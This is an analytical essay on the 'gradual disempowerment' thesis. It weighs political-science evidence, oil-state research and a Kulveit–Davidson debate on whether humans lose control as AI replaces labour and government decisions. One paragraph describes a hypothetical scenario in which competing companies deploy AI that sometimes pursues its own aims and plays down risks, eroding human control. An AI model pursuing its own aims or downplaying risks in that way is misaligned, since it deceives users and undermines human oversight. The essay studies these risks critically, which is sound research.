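How much depends on the loss of need can be illustrated with a small invented model. A government spends g on schools and clinics. Healthy, educated people produce more, which brings it a√g in extra taxes, and grateful voters bring it support worth v√g in the same units. It does best by maximising

(a + v)√g − g,

which means spending g = (a + v)²/4. If a is 8 and v is 2, it spends 25. When AI does all the work and a falls to zero, it spends 1. But if a was only 2 and v was 8, spending falls from 25 to 16, and people keep most of what they had. Kulveit and colleagues expect v to fall as well, because a government that doesn't need its people can more safely ignore or weaken elections. If v drops from 8 to 4 along with the loss of a, spending falls to 4. Evidence about the argument is therefore mostly evidence about the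 size of v, and about whether it depends on a.

### How closely policy follows public opinion now

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to American federal policy between 1981 and 2002, each covered by a national survey that recorded people's incomes. They estimated how much people with middle incomes and people richer than 90% of the population supported each proposal, and they scored the positions of major interest groups. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

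Taken alone, the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included affluent people and interest groups, this coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Middle-income people often got the policies they wanted, but apparently because richer people wanted them too.

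Critics replied that the model can't separate the two income groups reliably, because their views were so similar (a correlation of 0.78). In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. The original model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines policy.

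Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found in *Not Just Money* (2021) that German policy, like American policy, followed the views of better-off citizens more closely, although private donations matter less in German campaigns.

The claim that governments broadly give people what they want is defensible if judged by results, but shakier if judged by responsiveness, meaning what would happen if ordinary people's wants changed and nobody else's did. The difference could become important if AI replaces most work. Rich and middle-income Americans both have reasons to want good public schools now, partly because companies need educated staff. If companies no longer needed such staff, the two groups might agree less often, and the 185 disputed cases would be a better guide to the future than the other 1,594.

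### Votes without economic need

Other research isolates the effect of voting more directly. American states gave women the vote at different times, mostly between 1869 and 1920. Gaining the vote did not immediately make women more useful to the economy. Yet Grant Miller, in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), found that local public health spending rose soon afterwards and child mortality fell by 8 to 15%.

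Brazil provides a cleaner test. Voters there used to write a name or number on a paper ballot, and many with little schooling spoiled theirs by mistake. In 1998, municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters switched to machines that showed candidates' photographs. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), Thomas Fujiwara compared places just above and just below this threshold and found far fewer invalid votes in those with machines. As states adopted the machines, they shifted spending towards health care, and fewer mothers with little education had underweight babies. The mothers' work was worth no more to the state than before, but politicians now had to take their votes into account.

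In the invented model's terms, both studies show that v is well above zero. They can't show that v would stay there if a fell to zero, because both governments still needed people's work and taxes.

The history of taxation also provides evidence that being needed matters. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They found that governments raised taxes on the rich mainly when they conscripted mass armies, and much less when poorer people gained the vote. Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to the argument that if the poor had to fight, it was only fair that the rich pay. On that account, being needed gave people a moral claim as well as bargaining power, and people who are no longer needed might lose both.

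David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts more weight on bargaining power. Speaking to Rob Wiblin in August 2025, he argued that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects unemployed citizens to have far more time to protest, which would tempt governments to restrict protests. A government that needs people to work also has to let them travel and organise their own affairs, and it would lose that reason for allowing freedom if it no longer needed their work.

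Duvenaud adds that if everyone lives on a universal income from a fixed fund, one group's gain becomes another's loss, so people have less reason to defend one another's rights. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because everyone could campaign together for a larger fund.

Pensioners fit this theory poorly. Most no longer work, they don't serve in armies, and they cost the state a great deal, but few politicians risk angering them. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security, the US public pension, helped make older people unusually active in politics by giving them an income, free time and a benefit to defend. A universal income might have the same effect on everyone else.

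Someone who accepts the argument of Kulveit and colleagues could explain in several ways why pensioners keep their votes and pensions after they stop working. Pensioners worked for decades, and many voters see pensions as earned. Workers also expect to grow old, and without pensions they would have to support their parents. Most importantly, today's pensioners live among people whom the state does need. A government that cancelled elections to save money on pensions would also have to face its nurses, engineers and soldiers, but it would have no such workers to face if AI did all their jobs.

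These answers don't explain everything. Most rich democracies also support people with severe disabilities who have never held a job, in large part because their carers love them and other voters think it is right. Those motives needn't vanish when work does, but they failed to protect disabled people in Nazi Germany, who also had relatives. Pensioners show that a person can keep political influence without being economically useful, but they are much weaker evidence that a whole population could.

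### States that live on oil

A government with large oil revenues depends less on its citizens' work, and has done so for long enough that researchers can examine the results. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, compare such states to a government that taxes AI instead of workers. They take from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood a formula for the most that a state can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

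(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds. With an ε of 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP if workers receive 60% of all income, and just under 5% if they receive 5%. Such a state would have to find its money elsewhere.

Michael Ross published the best-known evidence that oil money hinders democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted how democratic it was five years later, controlling for its income, its earlier level of democracy and several other characteristics. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Ross suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, which weakens demands for representation.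 They can afford stronger security forces. Their economies also grow without the spread of education and skilled jobs that helps people organise.

A comparison between countries can mislead, however, because something else may cause both the reliance on oil and the lack of democracy. A weak dictatorship that can't collect taxes may drill for oil because it has no other source of money. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data on 168 countries, some of it going back to 1800. They also compared countries that began to rely on oil or minerals with similar ones that didn't. They found no general tendency for resource income to make countries less democratic, and in some tests it made them more democratic.

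Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed these data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to receive the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil were less likely to become democracies. If they are right, averaging over two centuries hid an effect that appears only when the state controls the revenue. But their result depends on where one divides the period, and they chose the division knowing the results of the earlier studies.

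This research is more worrying for people in dictatorships than for those in established democracies. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys working democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Similarly, it could matter a great deal whether a country has strong courts and elections before AI replaces most of its workers.

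Oil states also show that people can lose influence without becoming poor. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, the government pays for health care and employs a large share of working citizens. Saudis have many of their material wants met but can't vote out the government that meets them. Irwin, Wu and Barez write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but that is not a fair description of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

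The analogy with oil states is imperfect. Rulers funded by oil still need soldiers, police and officials, whom sufficiently capable AI could also replace, so the effect of AI might be stronger. But it might also be weaker, because income from AI would go first to companies, which may be able to resist a government or move abroad, while oil lies in one place and its revenue goes easily to whoever controls the ground.

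Irwin, Wu and Barez propose replacing lost revenue with a tax on final consumers' use of AI, which each country would collect on use within its borders. The tax would restore only part of the government's reason to care about its people, because the treasury would benefit if consumers had money to spend but would still not need them to work. They want governments to pass it soon, before the incentive to look after citizens has gone.

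### Whom an aligned AI would serve

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that states may lose the incentive to look after most people. But he calls the result a concentration of power among capital owners, executives and officials, because he can't see how these people would lose control too. They are few enough to negotiate with one another, and if AI is aligned (meaning that it reliably pursues the aims of the people it works for), their AI advisers will warn them when they are about to lose power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

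He also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than deciding for themselves would. Suppose the city's planners have neglected the outlying estate for 30 years, and an AI system replaces them. It asks the residents what they need, notices that they want to remain part of the town, and gives them a better service. Their wants now affect the result more than before. He thinks refusing to hand over such decisions could be a grave mistake.

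Kulveit replied that this depends on whom the system serves. If the government's AI is aligned to the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it is aligned to the president personally, he gains the powers of a dictator. Citizens don't control it in either case. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit adds that the most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments, so people shouldn't assume that an aligned AI will be aligned to them. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the strongest systems for themselves and deny citizens AI that could organise an effective protest.

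Davidson proposes giving everyone an AI that represents their own political interests. It would help residents notice when a decision harms them and say so. But the council might still be free to ignore them, and better arguments alone didn't stop Robodebt.

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that people in charge can also lose control. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say over how the government spends it. Kulveit concludes that formal power need not remain real power. The history supports him less than he suggests. Parliament executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Later kings gave up powers partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If this history is a guide, rulers who lost power to AI would probably notice and fight.

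Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly because they use "aligned" differently. Kulveit means a system that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between people's wants tolerably well. He agrees that the danger would disappear if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thinks that even if AI systems were aligned only in Kulveit's sense, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

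In his notes, Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose customers gain an advantage over one another by using AI that sometimes pursues its own aims. People adopt beliefs that justify this, prefer AI that plays down the risks, and dismiss those who warn them as sore losers. No one seizes power, but a growing share of the economy serves no human purpose. Davidson thinks this scenario might be plausible but isn't convinced that it is.

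He also objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI. That is a good reason to expect some correction if people keep the means to make it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how they might lose those means. Each crisis takes money and staff from long-term work, institutions hand more decisions to AI to save time, and officials get less practice at judging those decisions. Elections continue, but officials lack the skill to carry out a different policy if voters choose one.

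In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. Sahoo chose the equations and starting values behind these figures, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it. The proposed remedy, keeping some important decisions for human deliberation even when it is slower, would make sense even under much weaker assumptions. For example, the city could keep a few planners who know how to design bus routes.

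### Competition between AI companies

AI companies have already faced, on a smaller scale, the question of whether people with power would hold back to avoid losing control. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues would predict, because a company that cared enough about safety to make the promise decided that it couldn't keep it alone.

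A company might still hold back after an obvious failure. If AI agents it was testing broke into another firm's servers, its executives could see what had happened, and its reputation and legal position would be at risk. It might well stop training for a few weeks, even if its rivals carried on. Gradual disempowerment might never give executives such an occasion, because a council can slowly stop listening to its residents without any single incident like a break-in.

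Davidson expects the leading companies and governments to cooperate because they will deal with one another repeatedly. The standard model of such a situation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year if both hold back and 6 if both race. If only one races, it earns 15 that year, after which the other races too. Let δ be how much each company values next year's earnings relative to this year's. Holding back pays if

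10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ),

that is, if δ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Companies that care moderately about the future would hold back. But suppose that a year of racing secures a permanent lead, so that the company which races alone earns 15 every year from then on. Racing then pays better however patient the companies are. Davidson's optimism about coordination therefore requires that rivals can catch up, or that they can detect racing before it pays off.

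A few executives decide whether a company races or holds back. Citizens had no vote on whether Anthropic kept its promise. They can influence such companies through their choices as customers or through governments that choose to regulate, but Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken.

### Measuring a loss of influence

People could lose influence while elections continue, so researchers need some other way to detect the loss. Duvenaud mentioned a project called the Gradual Disempowerment Index, which aims to track how much control people are losing, but he gave no results. A website called *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

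Most such indicators record how much people use AI, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Suppose two shop owners have AI write all the software for their businesses. One finally has the booking system she always wanted, while the other no longer understands how the software sets his prices and is afraid to change anything. A figure for AI use would count them equally. The post suggests adding interviews and other studies of how people use the systems.

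*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that risked distorting users' beliefs or values, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so satisfaction would be a misleading measure of influence here too. However, the study concerns individuals and provides little evidence about whether governments still respond to them.

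A more direct method would repeat the work of Gilens and Page as institutions automate. Suppose a government now adopts 30% of proposals that 20% of citizens support and 60% of those that 80% support. Adoption rises by half a percentage point for each extra point of support. If ten years later the figures were 40% and 46%, it would rise by only a tenth of a point, and citizens would have lost most of their apparent influence even if turnout had gone up. Researchers would have to separate the views of ordinary citizens from those of the rich, which the original study struggled to do. They would also need to record opinions before any AI persuasion campaign.

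Such a measure still wouldn't show whether people could take back control of a decision. A city could test that by having its staff plan and run the buses without the software for one week a year. If they managed it, the council would know it could still replace the system. If they did worse each year, residents would have a warning that the city was losing this ability, which surveys and election results couldn't give them.
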